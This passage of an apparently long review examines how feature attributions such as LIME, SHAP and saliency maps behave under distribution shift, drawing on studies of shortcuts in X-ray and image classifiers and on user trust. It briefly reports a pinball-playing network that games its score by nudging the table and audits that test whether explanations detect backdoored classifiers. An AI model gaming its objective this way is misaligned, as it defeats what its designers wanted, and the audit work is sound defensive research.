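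They did measure how much the method of removal matters, by deleting the same random words in five different ways and comparing the models' accuracy. On a set of film-review sentences, replacing the words' internal codes with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than using the placeholder did. An attribution method that removes words has to use one of these ways, and its scores will partly depend on which one.

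Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds to each training batch a copy of every text with between 50% and 95% of its words removed, under the same label. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it by an average of 0.7 points on complete texts. After the new training, the best explanations found by random search scored up to 24 points lower on the faithfulness test that removes the highest-ranked words. Some of the earlier success probably came from the models' erratic behaviour on texts with words removed, which means that the test has the same problem as the explanations. The remedy also requires retraining the model, which a loan officer or a doctor cannot do.

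Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested how realistic LIME's artificial variants of an input are. They used a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity". For each of 717 test posts, they compared the variants with the most similar real posts from the training data, using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions. With 20 variants per post, the difference was statistically significant for all 717 posts. The classifier's outputs on the variants also differed from its outputs on the real posts in 72% of the comparisons with 20 variants and in all but one with 100. In a second experiment, on 188 photographs from ImageNet, both the inputs and the outputs differed every time.

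It is not surprising that variants of one post differ from other posts, since they all draw on the same few words. What matters more is whether the explanations suffer. Rahnama and Boström measured fidelity, the closeness of LIME's simple stand-in model g to the real model f, as

fidelity = 1 / (1 + |f(x) − g(x)|)

The study describes average fidelity as not much better than random, but found that fidelity was lower under larger shifts only in some cases. So although it clearly shows that LIME's inputs are unrealistic, its evidence that this is why the explanations are inaccurate is much weaker.

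A user can't rely on LIME's own measure of fit, R², to catch the problem. R² is the share of the model's local variation that LIME's simpler stand-in model reproduces. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports experiments in which sorting numerical features into bins changed LIME's attributions but left R² essentially constant.

### Filling the gaps with realistic values

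The main reply is to use conditional Shapley values, which fill in missing features with values that fit the known ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended Kernel SHAP to estimate them. One version gives more weight to past cases that are closer to the new case on the known features. On simulated data with ten correlated features, the average error of the scores fell from 1.182 with ordinary Kernel SHAP to 0.199 with the best of the versions tested. The researchers measured error against conditional Shapley values, so the comparison shows that the method estimates those values well but does not show that they are the right values to estimate.

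The choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the conditional scores showed a group of related features raising the predicted risk more than any other group, while ordinary Kernel SHAP showed the same group lowering it the most. Nobody knows the true scores in this case, but the researchers trust the conditional ones because of the simulations.

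In the example of the 25-year-old applicant, conditional values remove the effect of the quirk. Her age and her 4 years of work each imply the other, so knowing either one gives an expected score of 0.25. Both features get ½ × (0.25 − 0.45) = −0.10, with or without the quirk. With conditional values, Frye and colleagues likewise found far fewer wrong explanations of their outliers, and similar explanations for the two census networks.

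The drawback is that an input can get credit even when the model ignores it, as body mass index did in Chen and colleagues' mortality model. Here, years of work now gets half the credit, although the program doesn't use it. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten measurements, but the other seven still got non-zero scores.

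Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a reason to reject the repair altogether. They argue that an attribution should measure how the output changes when somebody changes one input and leaves the others alone. A model accepts any combination of inputs, even one that never occurs in the world, so the missing values should come from the reference data without regard to the known ones. This produces marginal Shapley values, which SHAP commonly computes. On this view, SHAP's usual method is correct, although Lundberg and Lee originally justified it only as an approximation to the conditional values.

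Fairness can be an argument for either conditional or marginal values. If a bank removes sex from its model, conditional values may still give sex a score and make an unbiased model look biased. If a developer trains a model to get the same information from other features, marginal values may give sex a score of zero and hide the bias. The first error matters more to someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses, and the second to someone who wants to know what information its decisions reflect.

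Neither marginal nor conditional values are reliable on shifted data. Marginal values depend on the model's behaviour on combinations that weren't in its training data. Conditional values depend on correlations in the reference data, which may no longer hold. If the bank expands to a region where people start work at 16, a 25-year-old there will typically have worked for 9 years, but a conditional calculation based on the old applicants will still fill in 4. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the simplest conditional method gives every feature the same score in the extreme case where none of a person's values occurs anywhere else in the data. Counting similar values as matches helps, but they found no clear rule for how similar the values should be.

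*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proposes a compromise that multiplies the model's output by p, the probability density of the input, so impossible combinations of feature values hardly count. The scores then add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), where x′ is the baseline. The method requires an estimate of p, and a very low p(x) would be a warning even without an attribution.

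The choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values remains open in 2026. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common software packages use marginal values, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as the standard in research. The second paper also notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, and estimates it with models pretrained for tabular data. Users may not prefer the more realistic version. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a variant clearest that draws every missing feature separately and so produces even more impossible combinations.

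### Cases from a new place

When the case itself comes from a new setting, an explanation can get worse even if the method has no random sampling or impossible applicants. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, tested this with three datasets:

- Terra Incognita: about 11,000 photographs of animals from automatic cameras at four locations.
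- VLCS: about 25,000 photographs of five kinds of object, from four older collections.
- Urban Land: figures for almost a million squares of land in nine world regions, from which a model predicts how much of each square is built up.

In each test, the researchers trained a model on all but one of the locations, collections or regions and tested it on the one they had left out. For the photographs, they used Grad-CAM, which computes a saliency map from a late layer of the network. To measure the map's fidelity, they blurred the photograph and then restored its pixels, from the highest saliency score to the lowest. If the map is faithful, the probability of the class should rise quickly. The fidelity score is the area under the curve of that probability as the pixels are restored.

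With ordinary training, fidelity on Terra Incognita fell from 0.778 at familiar locations to 0.584 at new ones. It also fell with two training methods designed to help models cope with new settings, from 0.742 to 0.597 with one and from 0.612 to 0.520 with the other. For Urban Land, the researchers compared the attributions with those of a model that experts had verified. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no agreement, the score fell from 0.535 to −0.113 in new regions.

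Li, Qiao and colleagues also report that explanations can be unreliable when the prediction is correct. Their evidence is a set of example photographs in which the network recognised the animal but the map highlighted tree branches. The averages don't isolate such cases, and with ordinary training the model classified only 46.1% of the photographs from new locations correctly. If the network did use the branches, the map is accurate and the fault lies with the network. The fidelity scores avoid confusing a fault in the network with a fault in the explanation, but half-blurred photographs are unlike the training data, so the measure has a version of the problem that Hase and colleagues describe.

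Their remedy changes the training. It takes two pictures x and x′ of the same class from different places and blends them, with a random share τ of the first. If g(x) is the attribution for x, the training penalises any difference between

g(τx + (1 − τ)x′) and τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′)

In other words, the explanation of a blended image should match the same blend of the original images' explanations. A map that gave every pixel the same score would satisfy this trivially, so a second penalty keeps the scores small. At new Terra Incognita locations, fidelity rose from 0.584 to 0.644 and accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%. The gains on VLCS were smaller, with fidelity rising from 0.819 to 0.840 and accuracy from 77.5% to 79.5%. Agreement with the experts' model on Urban Land rose to 0.471. The method helps, but on Terra Incognita it recovered less than a third of the fidelity lost when the location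 changed. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) changes the explanation method rather than the training, and reports more stable explanations on familiar and unfamiliar images.

### Stable scores and wrong predictions

Some recent studies of lending find that attributions barely change over time. In *CredWise* (2026), the ranking of features by their overall SHAP scores was almost identical for 2017 and 2018 (correlation 0.996), although the input distribution had shifted since the training period. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that the overall pattern of scores stayed nearly the same from year to year, while the order of the features fluctuated more. These results are averages over many applicants. They suggest that the models kept relying on much the same features, but they are weak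 evidence of whether any one applicant's explanation was accurate.

A change in a case's scores does not mean that the model treats the case differently. *VARSHAP* (2025) compared models trained on two datasets that differed only in one group of cases. For a point far from that group, where the models behaved the same way, LIME's scores stayed stable but SHAP's shifted considerably, because SHAP compares every case with the whole population.

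Even an accurate description of the model can mislead someone who wants to know whether to believe its prediction. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices from data that left out the poorest and richest tenths of areas, and then trained a linear model to imitate the network. The linear model predicted prices less accurately than the network on incomes within the training range, but more accurately on the highest incomes, where a more faithful imitation would have copied more of the network's errors.

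*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested the question directly on X-ray classifiers. The explanations changed between hospitals but did not identify the wrong predictions. For one type of network, the relation between how plausible a saliency map looked and whether the prediction was correct reversed from one hospital to the other, so a rule of thumb learned at the first would have misled doctors at the second.

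For some networks, a class activation map adds no independent evidence because it only spreads the class score over the image. The map gives each position (i, j) the value M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j), where Aₖ(i, j) is the strength of the network's k-th internal feature at that position and wₖ is that feature's weight for the class. If the network averages each feature over the image before applying the weights, the class score is the average of M plus a constant. When the score is wrong, the map's average plus that constant equals the same wrong score.

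## When have explanations exposed a model's poor fit, and when have they failed?

Saliency maps did not identify the wrong predictions at a new hospital, but attributions have exposed flaws in several models that had passed ordinary accuracy tests. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended attributions for this purpose when they introduced LIME. They listed dataset shift, another name for distribution shift, among the hardest problems to detect, and argued that explanations help developers see what to repair.

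### Newsgroup headers and snow

Their main example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity". It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that some predictions depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Without the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters instead.

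Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject to test the classifier outside the newsgroups. It classified only 57.3% of them correctly, not much better than guessing. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It did better than the first on the web pages (69.0%) but worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%), so anyone who chose between the two by the usual test, accuracy on newsgroup posts, would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

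The researchers then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to choose between the two classifiers. Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with six words per explanation. The workers were good at picking the better classifier, especially when a program had chosen posts whose explanations covered many different words. In another experiment, workers looked at the worse classifier's explanations and marked words for deletion. Three rounds of deletions, each taking under four minutes, made that classifier much more accurate on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

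The workers had to know that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but they didn't need to know anything about machine learning. In the first experiment, they also had a better classifier to compare with the bad one.

In the second example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students answered questions before and after seeing LIME explanations for the same photographs.

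| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but it is weaker evidence than the newsgroup experiments provide. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so we can't tell from this experiment whether explanations would also have lowered their trust in a good one.

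### Source tags and X-ray markers

Ribeiro and colleagues built the snow classifier to be bad. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a similar flaw that nobody had planted. They compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type called a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were highly accurate on the test photographs. The researchers explained the classifiers' outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

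For pictures of horses, the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for the same pictures highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and users of the collection had not noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

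The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reacting to his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a neural network that plays a pinball video game better than people do. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling over a scoring switch. This strategy would stop working if somebody updated the game to punish nudging, just as the bank's loan program stopped working when the legal limit changed. The heat maps helped reveal that the strategy depended on a rule, but people had to know pinball to see that the rule might change.

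The best-known medical case dates from the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). Their positive examples were 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific publications and websites. Their negative examples came from a collection of about 112,000 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources, medical or not, could therefore help a network get the right answer.

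The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible reasons for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so a different definition of the disease did not explain it.

They then looked at saliency maps. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, or the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the two sources. To test whether the networks used them, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose with the marker from the positive X-ray and fell with the marker from the negative one, and the change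 was significantly greater than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing at a new hospital cannot replace explanations, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, their networks also used patient positioning, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data as well. Such a shortcut can raise a model's score on outside data, whereas a saliency map can reveal it. The researchers conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before they use such models.

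### What the successful cases have in common

In all these cases, the people looking at the explanations already knew what a wrong reason would look like. Anyone can tell a tag from a horse, and a radiologist can tell a marker from a symptom. Ribeiro and colleagues built this kind of knowledge into a simulation. They added ten artificial features that predicted the answer in the training and validation data but not in the final test data. A simulated user, programmed to recognise every artificial feature as soon as it appeared, then chose between pairs of classifiers by looking at their explanations.

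The newsgroup and COVID-19 researchers also had data from outside the original setting. In the COVID-19 study, the networks did badly on the outside data, the saliency maps suggested why, and swapping the markers confirmed it. A doctor with one patient's X-ray and its saliency map has neither the outside data nor the results of a swap test.

Lapuschkin and colleagues missed a shortcut when they went through the heat maps for all 20 classes of photographs by hand. The neural network accepts only square pictures, so the software fills in the borders. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers noticed this only after a program had sorted the heat maps into groups of similar ones. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

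*RoentMod* (2025), which tests chest X-ray models by adding artificial signs of disease to images, also notes that finding shortcuts with saliency maps requires experts to review large sets of maps by hand. Even then, the explanations can be hard to interpret. *Mask of Truth* used SHAP on a model that detects enlarged hearts. Some explanations highlighted pacemakers, a shortcut any doctor would understand because people with heart disease are more likely to have one. When the researchers covered up the heart, the explanations highlighted areas near the edge of the image for no apparent reason, and a doctor who saw only those maps would not know what to do about them.

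### Clothes in a model trained on digits

These cases include only flaws that happened to be visible, so they do not show how often attributions miss a flaw. Controlled tests can show this because the researchers know in advance what is wrong with each model.

The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested how attributions respond to inputs unlike the training data. They explained images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, first with a model trained on those pictures and then with models trained on handwritten digits, birds and dogs, or a large collection of everyday photographs. If attributions could warn of an unfamiliar input, the explanation for a picture of a shirt should look clearly different when it comes from a model trained only on digits than when it comes from the model trained on clothes.

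They compared each pair of maps in two ways. The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how alike two images look by comparing the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and gives identical images a score of 1. The rank correlation measures whether the two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. It is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. These are some of the results for the model trained on digits:

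| Attribution method | Visual similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.41 | 0.03 |

VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across copies of the image with random noise added. Guided Backpropagation is a version of gradient saliency that discards negative signals as it works backward through the network.

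For most methods, the map from the wrong model looked a lot like the map from the right one, though the maps were less similar for LIME and Kernel SHAP. But for ten of the fifteen methods tested, the two maps ranked the pixels very differently, with a rank correlation close to zero.

A user can't use that difference. To notice that the ranking is unusual, the user would need to compare it with the ranking from a model trained on clothes, and anyone who had such a model would use it instead. The user has only one roughly shirt-shaped map from one model. Even with a second model, a low rank correlation would be hard to interpret, because retraining alone can reorder strongly correlated features such as neighbouring pixels.

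The same study found that some methods are insensitive to much of what a model has learned. When the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, hardly changed. These methods could not warn of a fault in the upper layers, because their maps do not depend on those layers.

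But attributions did well on the network that had learned to recognise sky and bamboo instead of birds and dogs. The researchers compared the maps with an ideal map, based on the model's attribution for the background alone, and found a similarity between 0.78 and 0.98 for all fifteen methods. So attributions can locate a visible background cue, at least for researchers who put it there and know which map to expect.

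### People judged the predictions

In this study, 54 people acted as quality testers for models that classified dogs by breed. They saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated each model from 1 (definitely don't sell it) to 5 (definitely sell it). Each tester used one of three methods: gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image) or Integrated Gradients.

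The normal model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods. The model that relied on backgrounds received 2, 2 and 3. Models trained on wrong labels received only 1, 2 and 1, although their attributions looked much like those of a model trained on correct labels. The testers rejected these models because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

In one condition, the testers saw dogs of breeds that the model had not been trained to predict, which is close to the situation in which a user would need a warning. They did not recommend the model, but they again cited its wrong predictions, not the attributions. They knew which breeds they were looking at, so they could spot the mistakes without a heat map. A loan officer or a radiologist often cannot check the answer until much later.

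Adebayo and colleagues point out that the result may be specific to dogs. They don't know whether people would still rely on the predictions in a task they know nothing about. Such people might pay more attention to the attributions, but they would also be less able to tell a bad attribution from a good one.

### Signals that the user does not know about

In the bird and dog test, the researchers knew that the backgrounds were the problem. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user does not know the problem. It describes an engineer who has to check a model that assesses knee arthritis before a hospital starts using it. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

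The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs. In each task they added an artificial signal to the training images of one class. It was either a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a model "spurious" if adding the signal to an image of another class changed its answer to the signal's class more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. Then they compared attribution maps, again with SSIM. These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays, from which the models estimate the age of a child's bones:

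| What the researchers compared | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, image with the tag, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model, image with the tag, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious model against normal model, image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

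In the first row, a user suspects that the model relies on the tag and tests an image that contains it. The maps mark the tag fairly well, but the second row shows that they mark it only slightly less for a model that does not use it. With gradient saliency on the dog pictures, the map was even closer to the ideal one for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious model (0.71). A user who saw a highlighted tag could therefore easily conclude that a sound model relies on it.

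The third row represents the engineer, who has only ordinary images without the tag. If the spurious model's maps look like a normal model's maps, she has no reason to suspect anything. The researchers conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so for three of the four methods the two models' maps did look different. But the engineer doesn't have the normal model for comparison, and she couldn't tell from the difference that a hospital tag caused it.

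None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. A heat map can mark a tag because the tag is in one place. Blur is a property of an area, so when a map highlights that area, a reader cannot tell whether the model used its content or its sharpness. Ribeiro and colleagues had already noted a similar limit of LIME. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches can explain why.

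Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated dog breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Only some knew that there might be spurious signals. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions.

The median rating for the spurious model was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with predictions alone, whether or not participants knew about the signals. The maps therefore seem to have made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2, knew about the signals and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, such as "stripes".

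Based on these results, the researchers advise that attributions can help confirm a suspicion about a visible signal if the user computes them for images that contain the signal and for the class it belongs to. To choose those images and that class, the user must already have the suspicion.

### An audit of 24 abnormal models

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, widened the test to many kinds of defect. They trained twelve normal image classifiers that differed only in random seed, and gathered 24 abnormal ones. Some abnormal models were obviously worse than the normal ones, for example because they were trained on very noisy images. Others performed almost normally on ordinary test images and failed only in special cases.

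To decide whether an explanation is unusual, they compared it with the explanations that the twelve normal models gave for the same image. If z is the map from the model under test, z₁ to z₁₂ are the maps from the normal models, and d is a measure of how different two maps look, then the anomaly score is

A = average of d(z, zᵢ) over the normal models / average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs of normal models

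A score of 1 means the map differs from the normal maps about as much as they differ from one another. A method "detects" an abnormal model if that model's average score over 50 images is higher than every normal model's.

All the methods detected nearly all of the obviously bad models. The other models were much harder, as these results for three attribution methods show:

| Defect | Number of models | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation |
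|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (a hidden pattern makes the model give wrong answers) | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Spurious cue (the class number printed on some training images) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Training on images with blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models with a missing class matter most for the question of unfamiliar inputs. One was trained without pictures of backpacks, another without academic gowns, and the third without Welsh springer spaniels. Each had zero accuracy on its missing class, but no method in the table detected the problem in any of them.

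Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the anomaly score was at least higher for images on which a model fails. They measured the probability that a random problem image has a higher score than a random normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Across the attribution methods, this probability was 94% to 100% for images with a backdoor pattern and 40% to 81% for images from a missing class. With Grad-CAM, it was 81% for the spaniel but only 58% and 59% for the other two classes.

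The researchers deliberately made the test easy. In practice, models also differ in their design and training settings, which would make abnormal maps harder to tell from normal ones. The researchers therefore regard a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as weak evidence for it. The test also provides twelve normal models trained for the same task, which a user of a single model would not have. However, one missing class out of a thousand is a small defect, and the results would probably be better for a model whose training data differed in many respects from the cases it is used on.

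### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the conclusion that explanations do not reveal unknown signals. They agree that people may not see these signals, but argue that the explanations often contain information about them.

They first object to the measurements. They generated heat maps of pure random noise, which can't contain any information about a model, and compared them using the similarity index SSIM. The noise maps for a spurious and a normal model had a similarity of 0.996. Perfect maps, which marked exactly what each model used, scored almost the same, at 0.991, so in this set-up SSIM did not distinguish an ideal explanation from a useless one. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues reported the opposite for random images, a similarity below 0.001. The results may differ because SSIM depends on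 how a program scales the pixel values. Either way, the contradiction is a reason to be careful with conclusions that depend on SSIM alone, including those about clothes and digits.

Cardozo and colleagues propose to replace the human viewer with a classifier. For each kind of signal, they train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that do not. They compute heat maps with Integrated Gradients and use the maps from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell which kind of model a map came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 models, where 50% is no better than guessing.

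The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier were as good as possible, its average loss, measured in bits, would be

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups of heat maps. D is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Real classifiers rarely get close enough to the optimum for this to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

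The tests used simple computer-generated images of shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the signal. The classifier was right for 72% to 83% of the maps of flat shapes and 99% to 100% of the maps of three-dimensional shapes. This held even for images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it, whose maps look normal to a person.

This is good evidence that heat maps can contain information that people miss, but weaker evidence that anyone could use that information to find an unknown signal. The person in the example did not know the signal, but the classifier had learned from dozens of models that relied on it. A hospital that wanted to use the method would have to guess the signal, plant it in the training data and train many models with and without it. The researchers also did not show that a classifier trained to recognise the effect of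 a stripe would recognise the effect of a hospital tag. They present the result as a reason to look for better ways of extracting the information.

### Newer tests on medical images

In November 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested the claim on a much larger scale, with real medical images. The researchers trained two networks on X-rays from an American hospital and tested them at the same hospital, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid or a collapsed lung. When a network reported a finding, it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors for the saliency maps to flag.

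To measure whether a heat map was plausible without asking a radiologist each time, they computed

E = share of the attribution inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, E is 1.5. A map that spreads its scores evenly over the image has an E of 1. If plausible maps accompanied correct predictions, E would be higher for correct findings than for false ones.

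E mostly failed to distinguish correct findings from false ones. At the original hospital, the probability that a correct finding had a higher E than a false one was 48% for one network and 52% for the other, where 50% is guessing. The network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding, did better, at 65% and 66%. In Hanoi, E became informative for one network (62%), but confidence was still better (69%).

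For that network, 56.6% of the reported findings in Hanoi were false. If doctors had kept only the half with the highest confidence, the share would have fallen to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most plausible heat maps would have lowered the share only to 50.3%, and at the original hospital would have raised it slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%. When the researchers added E to an error detector based on confidence and tuned at the original hospital, the detector never improved by more than a negligible amount.

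These are averages for one simple measure, and a radiologist might notice things in a map that E does not capture, such as a highlighted marker inside the chest area. But the heat maps were also poor at finding the disease. On images that radiologists had marked, the highest point of the better network's map lay inside the diseased area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark one point.

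Some of the errors at the new hospitals came from the decision threshold, not from which parts of the image the network used. At Stanford, one network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well above those without it, but it detected only 0.8% of cases, compared with 42.4% at the original hospital, because the threshold chosen at the original hospital did not suit Stanford. A heat map explains the network's score, so even a sensible map would not show a doctor that the threshold was wrong.

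Researchers have also found invisible signals like those Adebayo and colleagues planted. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, the images of patients with and without COVID-19 differ in sharpness and contrast. A network can use these differences, but a heat map cannot mark them because they have no specific location. The same study found no such differences in three collections compiled by medical professionals. *Mask of Truth* also warns that SHAP may miss the noise typical of a particular scanner.

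A patient's sex is another cue that is hard to see. Networks can recognise it in brain scans, although clinicians usually can't. If a disease is more common among the men than the women in the training data, a network may use signs of sex as a shortcut. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, argue that looking at attribution maps one by one will not reveal this, because the viewer would have to recognise the cue. They instead compare three models: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the patient's sex. For each model, they divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their typical attribution across the whole test set. If the model under test ranks the regions more like the sex-recognition model than the balanced model does, it is probably using sex as a shortcut.

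The resulting measures, tested on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, rose and fell with how strongly sex was linked to the label in the training data. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) also summarises many maps at once, by averaging the scores within each object in the pictures, and reports that this reveals shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the pictures. Both methods recover some of the information that Cardozo and colleagues found in heat maps. The method of Achara and colleagues does not require anyone to see the cue, but somebody still has to suspect that sex is the cue, have it on record for every patient and train two more models, which a doctor looking at a single scan cannot do.

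## Do explanations make people trust a model more on cases it was not built for?

A doctor with one scan and one heat map has little means of checking the map, but it may still influence the diagnosis. A sensible-looking attribution that gives no warning on an unfamiliar case could make a wrong output more convincing. This could happen in two ways, which need different evidence. Explanations might raise trust more on shifted data than on familiar data, or they might raise it by about the same amount on both and do more harm on shifted data only because the model makes more errors there.

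### How an equal rise in trust can do unequal damage

Suppose that people accept 50% of a model's wrong outputs when they see no explanations and 60% when they do. To find how many errors they accept, multiply the number of errors by the share accepted:

| | Model's error rate | Accepted errors per 100 cases, without explanations | Accepted errors per 100 cases, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
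| Familiar data | 10% | 5 | 6 |
| Shifted data | 40% | 20 | 24 |

The explanations change people's behaviour equally in both rows, but they add one accepted error per 100 cases on familiar data and four on shifted data. If they raised acceptance more on shifted data, to 70%, the last figure would be 28.

People who accept more outputs also accept more correct ones. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a correct output means deciding wrongly. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of correct and wrong outputs alike by 10 percentage points. At a 10% error rate, people accept 9 more correct outputs and 1 more wrong one per 100 cases, a net gain of 8 correct decisions. At a 40% error rate, they accept 6 more correct outputs and 4 more wrong ones, a net gain of only 2. Above 50%, the explanations lead to more wrong decisions than they prevent. The chest X-ray networks in the November 2026 tests sometimes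 exceeded that error rate when they reported a finding.

To tell the two claims apart, an experiment needs familiar and shifted cases, each with and without explanations. Let F be the share of wrong outputs that people accept on familiar data and S the share on shifted data, with a 1 for "with explanations" and a 0 for "without". The quantity of interest is

D = (S₁ − S₀) − (F₁ − F₀)

In the table, D is zero because explanations add 10 points in both rows. D would be positive if explanations raised acceptance more on shifted data, and negative if they made people relatively more critical there, for example because the explanations looked odd. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that users often face data from unknown distributions, but few experiments with people include all four conditions.

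### Three bathrooms in a small apartment

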